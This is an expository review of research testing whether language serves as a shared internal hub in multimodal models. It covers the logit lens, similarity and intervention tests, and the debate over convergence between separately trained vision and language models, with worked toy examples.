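# Language as a Shared Internal Space in Multimodal Models: Testing the Semantic Hub Hypothesis

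## What it means for language to be a hub inside a multimodal model

LLaVA is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. When the image is a plain red square, some of the vectors that LLaVA computes for it lie closer to the word "red" than to any other word in its vocabulary. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* with pure red, green, blue and black images and a prompt that asked for the colour without naming it. In the middle layers, the correct colour was the nearest word at up to a little over 20 percent of the image positions. Chance would produce almost no matches, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words.

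Results like this one support the broader idea that a model with several modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, images and audio) brings all its inputs into one internal space, where language provides the reference points. People often shorten this to "language is the hub" or "the model routes images through language". These phrases cover several claims of very different strength, and the red square example supports only some of them.

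### How the models are built

Most vision-language models join separately trained parts, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). An encoder, a network pretrained on images, cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector of features. A connector, which can be as small as a single projection, maps those vectors into the input space of the backbone, the large transformer that processes everything together. In an adapted model, the backbone is a language model that learned from text alone before the encoder was attached.

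*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes pretraining in the LLaVA design. The image vectors form a prefix to the text, and training updates only the connector, because the language model is frozen and the training signal does not reach the encoder. The connector can reduce its error only by producing vectors that a text-trained network can already turn into the right words, so image positions in such a model are probably at least somewhat word-like.

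Pretraining the backbone on text also affects how well it uses images. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares a ready-made encoder, already trained to match images with captions, with an encoder trained from scratch alongside the backbone. The two did equally well when the backbone also started from scratch. When the backbone was a pretrained language model, the ready-made encoder did worse, mostly on questions about charts, printed text and visual detail. The paper hypothesizes that the ready-made features miss fine detail and that a backbone already trained on text has to rework them.

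A native multimodal model is a single network trained on images and text together from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a version in which image patches are mapped to vectors and interleaved with text tokens, and the network learns to predict the next token. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared 457 trained models and found no inherent advantage in having a separate image encoder, which makes the native design a serious competitor to the adapted one.

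Native models may also end up organised around language rather than neutral between modalities. The training in *More Than Seeing* counts errors only on text tokens, so what the network computes about an image reduces the error only if it helps to predict words. A word-like state at an image position could therefore be left over from text pretraining or produced by the training objective, and examining the state alone is not enough to tell which.

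### Tokens, hidden states and word vectors

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. In LLaVA, an image patch also takes up a token position, although it has no vocabulary entry. Each position starts with a vector, which comes from a table of input word vectors for text tokens and from the connector for image patches.

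The layers then change these vectors one after another. Each layer computes an update for a position from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and adds the update to what was there before:

new vector at position i = old vector at position i + update computed from positions 1 to i

A position's hidden state is the vector it holds after a given layer. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, while the largest has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192.

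To produce a word, the model multiplies the hidden state after the last layer by a matrix that holds one output word vector for every vocabulary entry. This gives each word a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can do this multiplication early, say after layer 20 of 32. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which words would score highest if the model stopped there.

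The other common tool is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths.

### From human memory to Llama-2

The word "hub" comes from research on human semantic memory, the general knowledge of what things are. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (Lambon Ralph, 2014) traces an older view back to Wernicke and Meynert, in which a concept is the joint activity of separate stores across the brain. Tasting an apple, for example, would activate the taste store, which would then activate the stores for its look and its name. On this view, only widespread brain damage could destroy concepts themselves.

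Semantic dementia does not fit that prediction. Patients have damage centred on the anterior temporal lobes and gradually lose their knowledge of things in every modality, including words, pictures, sounds, smells and touch. Their perception and their memory for everyday events remain largely intact. The hub-and-spoke theory explains this by adding a hub that connects the modality-specific stores, or spokes. Rogers and colleagues built a computer simulation of the theory that learned to take one kind of information, such as the outline of an elephant, and produce the rest through a layer of hub units. Damaging those units reproduced the main features of the disease. Lambon Ralph compares the spokes to ingredients and the hub to a recipe, because the same ingredients can make either croissants or buttered crumpets.

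In the hub-and-spoke theory, both the hub and the spokes contribute to processing meaning. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation of the hub region slowed people's naming of animals and objects, while stimulation of a parietal region slowed only the naming of objects that people handle. The hub belongs to no single modality, and an object's name and verbal description are among the spokes. A hub in which English words serve as reference points therefore departs from the original theory.

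Neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain has a hub. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) call the question of how the brain binds a concept together controversial. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* reviews accounts without a hub, including a proposal that language provides the structure for generalising across concepts. That proposal is arguably closer to what people now say about multimodal models than the hub-and-spoke theory is.

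The step to language models came from a study of translation. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, whose training text was 89.70 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. They showed it four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", and applied the logit lens at every layer. The last layer correctly gave "花", the Chinese for "flower". Layers before it gave the English word "flower", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. For translation into Chinese in the largest model, the pattern had distinct phases:

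| Layers | What the logit lens showed |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No word stood out |
| 41–70 | The English version of the right word led |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word led |

Wendler and colleagues interpret their results to mean that Llama-2's shared representation consists of concepts, which lie nearer to English words because English dominated the training, and not that the model translates into English and then out again. They also measured how much of a hidden state affects word scores. Until about layer 70, the figure was only around 20 percent of what a word vector itself would show, so most of the hidden state pointed in directions the logit lens cannot detect.

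Later work suggests that the role of English depends more on the model and the measurement method than it first appeared. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states. The logit lens gave the most weight to English, while a geometric method, which identifies the language cluster each state falls into, found much less of it. A "tuned" version of the lens shifted the estimate toward the language of the task, but this lens learns to imitate the model's final state and may overwrite any English that was there. English was also less prominent in Aya-23 and even less so in Apertus, two models with stronger multilingual ability than Llama-2. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) mentions a finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has concept representations that belong to no particular language.

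Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which method best reflects the computation, because they ran no interventions and there is no known right answer to check the methods against. A statement that a model "works in English" is incomplete unless it includes the method used to reach that conclusion.

### The hypothesis in two inequalities

Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) extended the idea from languages to other data types: computer code, arithmetic, images and sound. Their semantic hub hypothesis is that a model's early layers map every data type into a shared space, its middle layers compute in that space, and its late layers turn the result into output. A model could in principle instead process each data type in a separate region of its space.

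Their first condition concerns matching inputs. Let w be an input of one data type, say a photograph. Let v be an input of another data type with the same meaning, say the photograph's caption, and let u be an unrelated input of the same type as v, say the caption of some other photograph. M stands for the model's internal representation of an input, and sim for a measure of similarity. The matching inequality is:

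sim(M(w), M(v)) > sim(M(w), M(u))

In the experiments, M(w) is usually the hidden state at the last position of the input after a chosen layer, and sim is cosine similarity.

The other condition is about the dominant language, the one that made up most of the training text. Let w now be the beginning of a text in a different language. Let a be the word that would continue it in the dominant language, b the word that would continue it in the text's own language, and emb(a) and emb(b) their output word vectors. The anchoring inequality is:

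sim(M(w), emb(a)) > sim(M(w), emb(b))

Wu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese phrase that means "This paper is so hard to". In a model trained mostly on English, the hidden state at the end of the phrase should lie closer to "write" than to the Chinese word for "write". They measure closeness here with the dot product, so the test is equivalent to comparing the two words' probabilities under the logit lens.

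Both conditions compare two similarities instead of setting a threshold for one, because a raw similarity between vectors with thousands of dimensions is hard to interpret. This is sensible, but it makes the matching inequality easy to satisfy. For example, a similarity of 0.12 for a matching pair and 0.10 for a mismatched pair would be enough. A model could even satisfy the inequality with every image vector far from every text vector, as long as each image is slightly closer to its own caption than to other captions.

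In most models, the anchoring inequality cannot be applied directly to images, because the vocabulary contains no image "word" to serve as b. Wu and colleagues therefore tested only the matching inequality on images and sound. Their check on the colour squares is a related but finer-grained test that compares single image positions with vocabulary words. The evidence that English anchors the processing of Chinese is therefore more direct than the evidence that it anchors the processing of images.

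### Similarity, readability and dependence

"Language is the hub" can mean any of these:

- The similarity claim: matching inputs from different modalities have closer hidden states than non-matching ones.
- The readability claim: comparing the hidden states of non-text inputs with text vectors yields a description of those inputs in words.
- The dependence claim: the model's answers about non-text inputs need these word-like states.

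All of these claims concern the inside of a single model, not whether separately trained models come to resemble one another. Strictly speaking, only the dependence claim describes routing through language. Neither inequality involves the model's answers.

Similarity does not guarantee readability. BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant language, had similar hidden states for translations of the same sentence, but the tokens nearest to its middle-layer states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Similarity and readability can also both hold without dependence, as an invented example shows.

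Suppose a toy model represents every input with four numbers. Text about red has a 1 in the first slot, and text about green has a 1 in the second. The output word vectors for "red" and "green" point along those same slots, respectively. An image of a red square produces (1, 0, 2, 0), and an image of a green square produces (0, 1, 0, 2). The model represents the colour of each image twice, once in the word slots and once, more strongly, in the last two slots, which no word uses.

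The red square has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the text "red" and of 0 with the text "green", so the similarity claim holds. The logit lens gives "red" a score of 1 and "green" a score of 0, so the readability claim holds too. If the later layers name the colour by comparing only the third and fourth slots, the model still answers "red" when an experimenter erases the word slots or fills them with the values for green. The dependence claim is therefore false for this model, and examining its hidden states alone could not have shown this.

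The toy example is crude, but the possibility it illustrates is plausible. Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle-layer hidden state in Llama-2 lies outside the directions that matter for words, so there is plenty of room for other information that later layers could use instead.

### From present to used

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about the inside of models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle one the effects of interventions, and the top one counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. For example, decoding "red" from a hidden state shows only an association. The claim that the model computes with that information is causal, so testing it requires changing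 the state and observing the output.

Researchers often miss this distinction. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals, and about half could be read as claiming more than their methods could support. Wu and colleagues followed their comparisons with interventions to rule out that the shared space was a "vestigial byproduct" of training. They inserted English word vectors and changed the model's answers.

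Interventions differ in strength, however, as a small change to the toy model shows. The later layers now add the slots, and the model answers "red" if the first and third together exceed the second and fourth. When an experimenter gives the model the red square and writes a 5 into the second slot, green now totals 5 and red 3, so the model answers "green", which shows that the word-like state is sufficient to change the answer.

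The model does not need the word slots to answer "red" for the original red square. Red still wins by 2 to 0 when both are erased, and by 1 to 0 when the other two slots are erased instead. Either pair is enough on its own, so a model can use a word-like state without depending on it, and a failed test of necessity does not prove that the state is unused. The result of an intervention also depends on its size. With the values that a real green square puts in the word slots, the count is 2 to 1 and the answer stays "red"; flipping it took an artificially large value.

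In real models, one standard way to run both tests is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the logic using a clean run and a corrupted run. In the colour case, the clean input could be a red square and the corrupted input a green one. If copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the answer "red", the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If copying the state from the corrupted run into the clean run removes the answer "red", the clean state was necessary to maintain it.

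The necessity and sufficiency tests can give different results for the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", using the vectors of the two words, an attention head in the first layer and a neuron in the second. The necessity test picks out all of these parts. The sufficiency test picks out only the neuron, because its value in the clean run already reflects the effects of the earlier parts. The same caution applies to a hub. If a state from a middle layer restores the answer about a picture, the state contained what the model needed, but its word-like part may not be what restored the answer.

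Steering, where an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the hidden states and the output changes accordingly, has a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues describe it as finding a control handle. The added vector may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model does not use without the intervention. They also define necessity more strictly than Heimersheim and Nanda do, as a counterfactual about a specific input that requires stating what stays fixed. They still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step.

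Testing the dependence claim requires removing the word-like part of the states at the image positions and checking whether the model's answers about the image go wrong. This is hard to do cleanly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that replacing a state with zeros or noise can put a model in conditions that never occur in normal use. A wrong answer may then result from that disruption rather than from the loss of the word-like part. Copying in states from another real image reduces this risk, but it also replaces everything else those positions held.

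## Telling a hub inside one model from convergence between models

An image model trained without text and a language model trained without images can still arrange their representations of the same things in similar ways. This similarity between separately trained models is called inter-model convergence. Researchers sometimes cite it as support for the idea that language is a hub, which is a separate claim about the representations inside one model. Convergence may make a hub more plausible, but it cannot replace a test of the multimodal model in question.

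### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known version of the claim, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this sense, a photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same event in the world. As models grow and learn more tasks, fewer ways of representing the data work for all of those tasks, so strong models should end up with similar representations.

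Huh and colleagues also gave a proof for an idealised world. Each event there has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and a model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. Up to a constant, the dot product of two vectors then approaches the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The proof assumes that each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description, so these probabilities are the same in both modalities. An image model and a text model therefore learn the same similarities. The proof fails if either modality leaves something out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and text do leave things out. For example, a caption cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot easily convey the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech".

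Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks represented a set of photographs of places more similarly to one another. To compare across modalities, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

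Researchers call such agreement representation alignment. The term refers to a correspondence between vectors, not to whether a model behaves safely.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two separately trained models usually have vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same slot has no common meaning. Researchers therefore compare how each model arranges a set of items. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, they listed the k images closest to its image and the k captions closest to its caption, and counted how many items appeared on both lists:

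overlap = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

An invented example with five items and k = 2 shows the calculation. Suppose the image model places its images along a line, with the dog at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the car at 7 and the bus at 9. The language model also places its captions along a line, with the wolf caption at 0, the dog caption at 4, the cat caption at 5, the car caption at 7 and the bus caption at 9.

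| Item | Two nearest images | Two nearest captions | Shared, divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Car | bus, cat | cat, bus | 1 |
| Bus | car, cat | car, cat | 1 |

The overlap is 4 / 5 = 0.8. Random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each one contains two of only four candidates. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance level falls to about 0.01, so the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is well above chance. The measure ignores how far apart neighbors are. The wolf gets a full score even though it is 1 away from the dog among the images and 4 away among the captions.

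Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the similarities instead. It compares the two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of items, after centring each table, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely they match.

### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons both measures can rise regardless of what the models learned. First, unrelated vectors get a CKA score above zero, and this baseline grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wider models look more alike. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favors deeper models. Two models with 30 layers each produce 900 scores, and the highest may be high by chance.

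Their remedy is permutation calibration. The researcher shuffles the captions, so that each image is paired with a random one, and repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers. Several hundred shuffles give a distribution of scores that arise with no real correspondence. The 95th percentile of that distribution becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold

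For example, an observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 shrinks to about 0.08.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other in small neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement, since two models that matched in their full geometry would also match in their neighbourhoods.

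In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disputed the word "local". Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on the sizes of similarities. Either difference could explain why its trend faded. To separate them, the researchers built a measure that covers the whole collection but does not depend on those sizes. For each model they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counted the links that both trees contained. In the five-item example, the image tree links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–bus. The caption tree links wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–car and car–bus. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75.

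With 500 shuffles per pair, all 204 model pairs scored above chance on both neighbour overlap and tree overlap, and both scores tended to rise with model size. You et al. then made a shared link count for less when its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10 percent mismatch cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, only 39 percent of the neighbour overlap and 35 percent of the tree overlap remained. Some of this loss follows from how the measure is built. The increase with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative.

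Both teams therefore find that models match far more closely in which items are neighbours than in how far apart items are. The evidence that models also match across the whole collection is weaker than it appears, because a minimum spanning tree always contains each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. Tree overlap is therefore partly a repeat measurement of local structure, which may be why its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

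### Larger collections, newer models and better captions

Even after calibration, it is unclear how fine-grained the shared structure is. With only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 original queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, with a version of OpenLLaMA. The overlap between the two models' sets of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

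The lower score is partly expected because the test is harder, and 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for a collection of that size. However, pairs of models from the same modality kept much more of their overlap under the same treatment. Koepke and colleagues describe how a vision model and a language model can make reasonable but different matches. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

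When Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of neighbours, at one percent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. One percent of 15 million items is 150,000, enough to cover a broad category. They reply to Gröger and colleagues that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about one percent, so in their view the "local" agreement that survived calibration was agreement about coarse categories. The dispute is mostly over how small a neighbourhood must be to count as local.

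They then tested whether the upward trend continues in newer models, using 55 language models and the original Wikipedia items. For models that surpassed the strongest one in the 2024 study, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off when they ranked the models by tests of knowledge and reasoning. The old trend line predicted the new scores worse than guessing their average. The trend partly held when they ranked models by how well they predict text or complete everyday descriptions.

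Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this result to the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer image-only encoder, on several datasets. The correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset of careful, detailed human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, which suggests that it tracks world knowledge better than general ability.

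The two papers conflict less than their main claims suggest. Herbst and colleagues also found a weak trend on Wikipedia captions. Their main tests used 1,024 items and k = 10, so they test coarse structure and do not answer the objection about fine detail. On their better datasets, overlap was also clearly lower between vision and language models (slightly above 0.3) than between two models of the same modality (about 0.5).

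Captions could explain part of that gap as well. Two people who describe the same picture mention different things, and a language model's vector for one caption reflects the choice of details as well as the scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treated this as measurement error, using several captions per scene to estimate how reliable a single one is. Under the assumptions of the method, the observed CKA is a product:

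observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the images × reliability of the captions

If the images are perfectly reliable and the captions have a reliability of 0.5, a corrected value of 0.65 corresponds to an observed value of about 0.33. Kutlu compared a DINOv2 encoder with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. For the eleven models outside the BLOOM family, scores on the photographs ranged from 0.27 to 0.52 before correction and from 0.64 to 0.67 after it, so most of the differences between these models came from the captions. The correction can also change rankings. On the video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than all three 7-billion-parameter models before correction, but lower than two of them afterwards.

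After correction, the encoder's match with large language models on photographs was 0.058 below its best match with an image encoder of another family. Kutlu had decided in advance to count the gap as real only if its whole uncertainty interval was above 0.05. The interval ran from 0.045 to 0.072, so the result was inconclusive.

The nearly closed gap does not contradict the large gap that Koepke and colleagues found, because CKA mostly reflects the broadest differences between items. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they found that agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models when they used CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when they compared the full ranking of distances. Longer captions helped only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Kutlu's correction also cannot restore what every captioner leaves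 out, since it estimates the match with an average human caption rather than with the scene itself.

Multimodal models must often tell similar scenes apart. Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, scored image models against language models using correct captions, unrelated captions and near misses. A near miss might change "a brown dog chasing a red ball" to "a brown dog chasing a blue ball". Four similarity measures, including CKA, separated correct captions from unrelated ones, but near misses scored almost the same as correct captions. A high score therefore doesn't show that the models match on the details a user might ask about.

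These tests support a modest form of convergence. Separately trained vision and language models share coarse categories well beyond chance, and on suitable data, more capable models share more. The tests do not support the claim that the models have nearly the same representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even nearly identical representations would not by themselves establish that the models represent a single underlying reality.

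### Whether scale could remove the mismatch

Huh and colleagues expected agreement to grow with scale, up to a limit set by the information the modalities share. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit matters a great deal, and that the mismatch lies in the data and should persist at any scale.

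Their argument starts with a condition on linear maps, the simplest kind of connector. A linear map can carry one model's concepts exactly onto another's if and only if every linear relation among the concepts in the source space also holds in the target space. For example, if the image vectors satisfy zebra = horse + stripes, the text vectors must too, because a linear map sends the sum of two vectors to the sum of their mapped versions.

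Gideoni and colleagues then looked for relations that the modalities do not share. They collected images for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies of the form "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75 percent of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45 percent of the time. Many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to recognise from a handful of pictures. In a separate test on captioned photographs, the typical difference between image similarities and caption similarities was 3.3 times the difference between two text models. The difference between two vision models was only 1.3 times the difference between two text models.

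These results make a perfect match unlikely, but they do not show how close the match can get. The theorem concerns exact equalities, which real vectors rarely satisfy. A linear map can also fit any set of concepts exactly if their source vectors are linearly independent, which is possible whenever there are no more concepts than dimensions. The claim about scale is an inference from the nature of the data, and the vision models' analogy scores did rise slightly with size.

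Gideoni and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment on generalisation. They trained a version of LLaVA whose encoder had learned from image labels, without captions, and removed a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the paired images and text. The encoder could already recognise these things and the language model already knew the words. If the two shared enough structure, a connector trained on other concepts should also have worked for the missing ones. The model named the missing concepts in 21.5 percent of test images, compared with 87.3 percent after training on the full data. In a much smaller model, the figures were 1.2 and 84.0 percent.

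So a connector can work largely as a lookup table for the concepts in its training data and generalize poorly to others. The 21.5 percent in the larger model suggests some transfer may occur, although Gideoni and colleagues could only speculate about its cause.

### The two claims compared

The semantic hub hypothesis concerns what happens after such a connector is in place. It differs from convergence on every point that matters for a test:

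| | Convergence between models | Hub inside one model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Two or more, trained separately | One |
| Map fitted by the researcher | Allowed | Not needed, and would weaken the test |
| What researchers measure | Whether two models arrange the same items alike | Whether matching inputs lie close together, whether their states are readable as words, and whether answers need those states |
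| Intervention | Only after joining the models into a new one | Change a hidden state and observe the answer |
| Place of language | One modality among equals | Source of the reference points |

Comparisons between models can allow for a map between their spaces. Rotating all the vectors of one model does not change neighbour overlap or CKA, so these measures in effect allow a rotation between the two spaces. Other researchers fit an explicit map. In a multimodal model, the connector is part of the model, and training has already settled what it does. A researcher who fitted a further map between image states and text states could create the correspondence that the test is supposed to find.

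Intervening on one model cannot affect a separate model, because the two have no common output. Stitching, which joins the models with a trained layer, makes such interventions possible, but they then show how the new combined model works.

The two claims also differ on the role of language. In the Platonic hypothesis, text and images are both partial views of the world, so Huh and colleagues gave symmetrical advice to train on text to get the best vision model and on images to get the best language model. In the hub hypothesis, the model's main training language has a special position because the shared space is partly readable in its words. Evidence that vision and language models converge is therefore not evidence that language is central. If anything, full convergence would make the choice of modality matter less.

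### Why neither claim implies the other

A hub can exist without any prior convergence. Suppose an image encoder gives a cat the vector (1, 0, 0), a dog (0, 1, 0) and a car (0, 0, 1). All three are equally dissimilar, so the encoder contains no trace of the fact that cats are more like dogs than like cars. Suppose the language model's word vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "car", which do reflect it. A linear connector can still send each image vector exactly to its word:

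connector(a, b, c) = a × "cat" + b × "dog" + c × "car"

The backbone then receives a word vector for every image. Similarity, readability and dependence all hold at its input, the last because the backbone has no other information about the image. All of this results from training the connector. If the encoder had a fourth slot for wolves, and the connector had not been trained on wolf images, nothing would make the connector map that slot near "wolf". Gideoni and colleagues found this failure with pizza and umbrellas.

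Real models show a milder version of the same separation. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to place each image and its caption close together in one space. On two datasets, Herbst and colleagues found less neighbour overlap between CLIP's encoders than between the best pairs of vision and language models that had never been trained together. Training for a shared space therefore does not necessarily produce the most similar arrangements.

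Convergence can also occur without a shared space. Suppose a language model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and an image model has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with (0, 1) for a photograph of a cat and (−1, 0) for one of a dog. Similarities within the two models are identical, so neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1, and they stay at 1 if more items are added with the same rotation. But the cosine similarity between the cat photograph and "cat" is 0, while its similarity with "dog" is 1. The photograph therefore fails the matching inequality of Wu and colleagues, which requires it to lie closer to its own caption than to another.

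A multimodal model could keep images in a separate region of its representation space but arrange them the way it arranges text. Its image and text states would then have a high neighbour overlap, which would suggest a hub where there is none. To test whether the states themselves are similar, a researcher has to compare them directly, using a measure that changes when the states of one modality are rotated.

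### A frozen language model that reads images

One experiment appears often in arguments for both claims. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, and several image encoders. They then used captioned images to train a single linear layer between each encoder and GPT-J. The layer turned each image into a series of vectors that GPT-J processed as if they were the start of a text.

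GPT-J could then describe the pictures, but how well depended on the encoder. CLIP was trained on images with full captions, NFRN50 on images with category labels, and BEIT on images alone, by filling in hidden parts. On pictures of 50 kinds of animal, GPT-J's caption named the right animal 59 percent of the time with CLIP, 43 percent with NFRN50, 13 percent with BEIT, and 0.4 percent with an untrained encoder.

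BEIT's captions often got the exact category wrong but seem to have preserved coarse properties, such as habitat or having flippers. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about as closely related to the right one as in the errors made with CLIP. On questions about images, the BEIT version answered 31.7 percent correctly when given four examples first, compared with 37.0 percent for a version of the system that saw no image. Additional training of BEIT on labelled categories greatly improved its captions.

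Merullo and colleagues concluded that language models and vision models learn similar conceptual spaces, and that the similarity with image-only encoders is mostly coarse. The experiment shows that a language model can use visual information without changes to its weights. Since a linear layer can only rescale and mix the encoder's features, the encoder must already have made that information easy to extract. The failure with an untrained encoder confirms that the linear layer alone was not enough.

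The result from Merullo and colleagues is weaker evidence for convergence between models. The encoder that worked best had learned from language, so its match with GPT-J did not arise independently. BEIT is the only trained encoder in the main comparison that had not learned from language, and its results agree with the later findings of coarse overlap. Merullo and colleagues also held no concepts out of the layer's training. The later experiment on held-out concepts suggests that much of such a layer's success can come from the pairs it learned from.

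The experiment is indirect evidence for a hub. It shows that images can enter a text-trained model through its input and affect the words it produces, which is true of any working adapted model. Merullo and colleagues did not examine GPT-J's middle layers, so the image states there could have been word-like or could have pointed in directions that no word uses. They also did not remove or replace any states, so they did not test the dependence claim.

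Prior convergence may still affect how well a hub works, since a connector has less to memorise when both sides already share some structure. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose encoders had more neighbour overlap with the language model tended to do better on tests where vision-language models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The correlation was close to zero on two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning, so general encoder quality is unlikely to explain the better scores. But Gideoni and colleagues did not increase an encoder's overlap and check whether the model then failed less often, so it remains uncertain whether better-matched representations were the cause.

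## Comparing hidden states and reading them in words

Researchers can test the similarity and readability claims by comparing vectors, without changing anything inside the model. These tests take little compute, but their results depend heavily on the baseline.

### The similarity test

The test of the matching inequality has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of inputs with the same meaning, such as photographs and their captions.
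2. Run each input through the model separately and save the hidden state at its last position after every layer.
3. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity within every matching pair and take the average.
4. Do the same for non-matching pairs, such as each photograph with the caption of a different one.
5. Subtract the average for non-matching pairs from the average for matching pairs.

The result for each layer is:

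gap = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of non-matching pairs

The subtraction matters because the hidden states in a layer often share a large component. If two unrelated sentences have a similarity of 0.90 and two translations have a similarity of 0.93, only 0.03 of the translations' score reflects their shared meaning. The shared component changes with depth, so each layer needs its own baseline.

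Wu and colleagues ran the test on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They used Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced. Models tend to switch back to their dominant language after a complete sentence, so the researchers added the unfinished phrase "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to each sentence. The hidden states of translations were closer to each other than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

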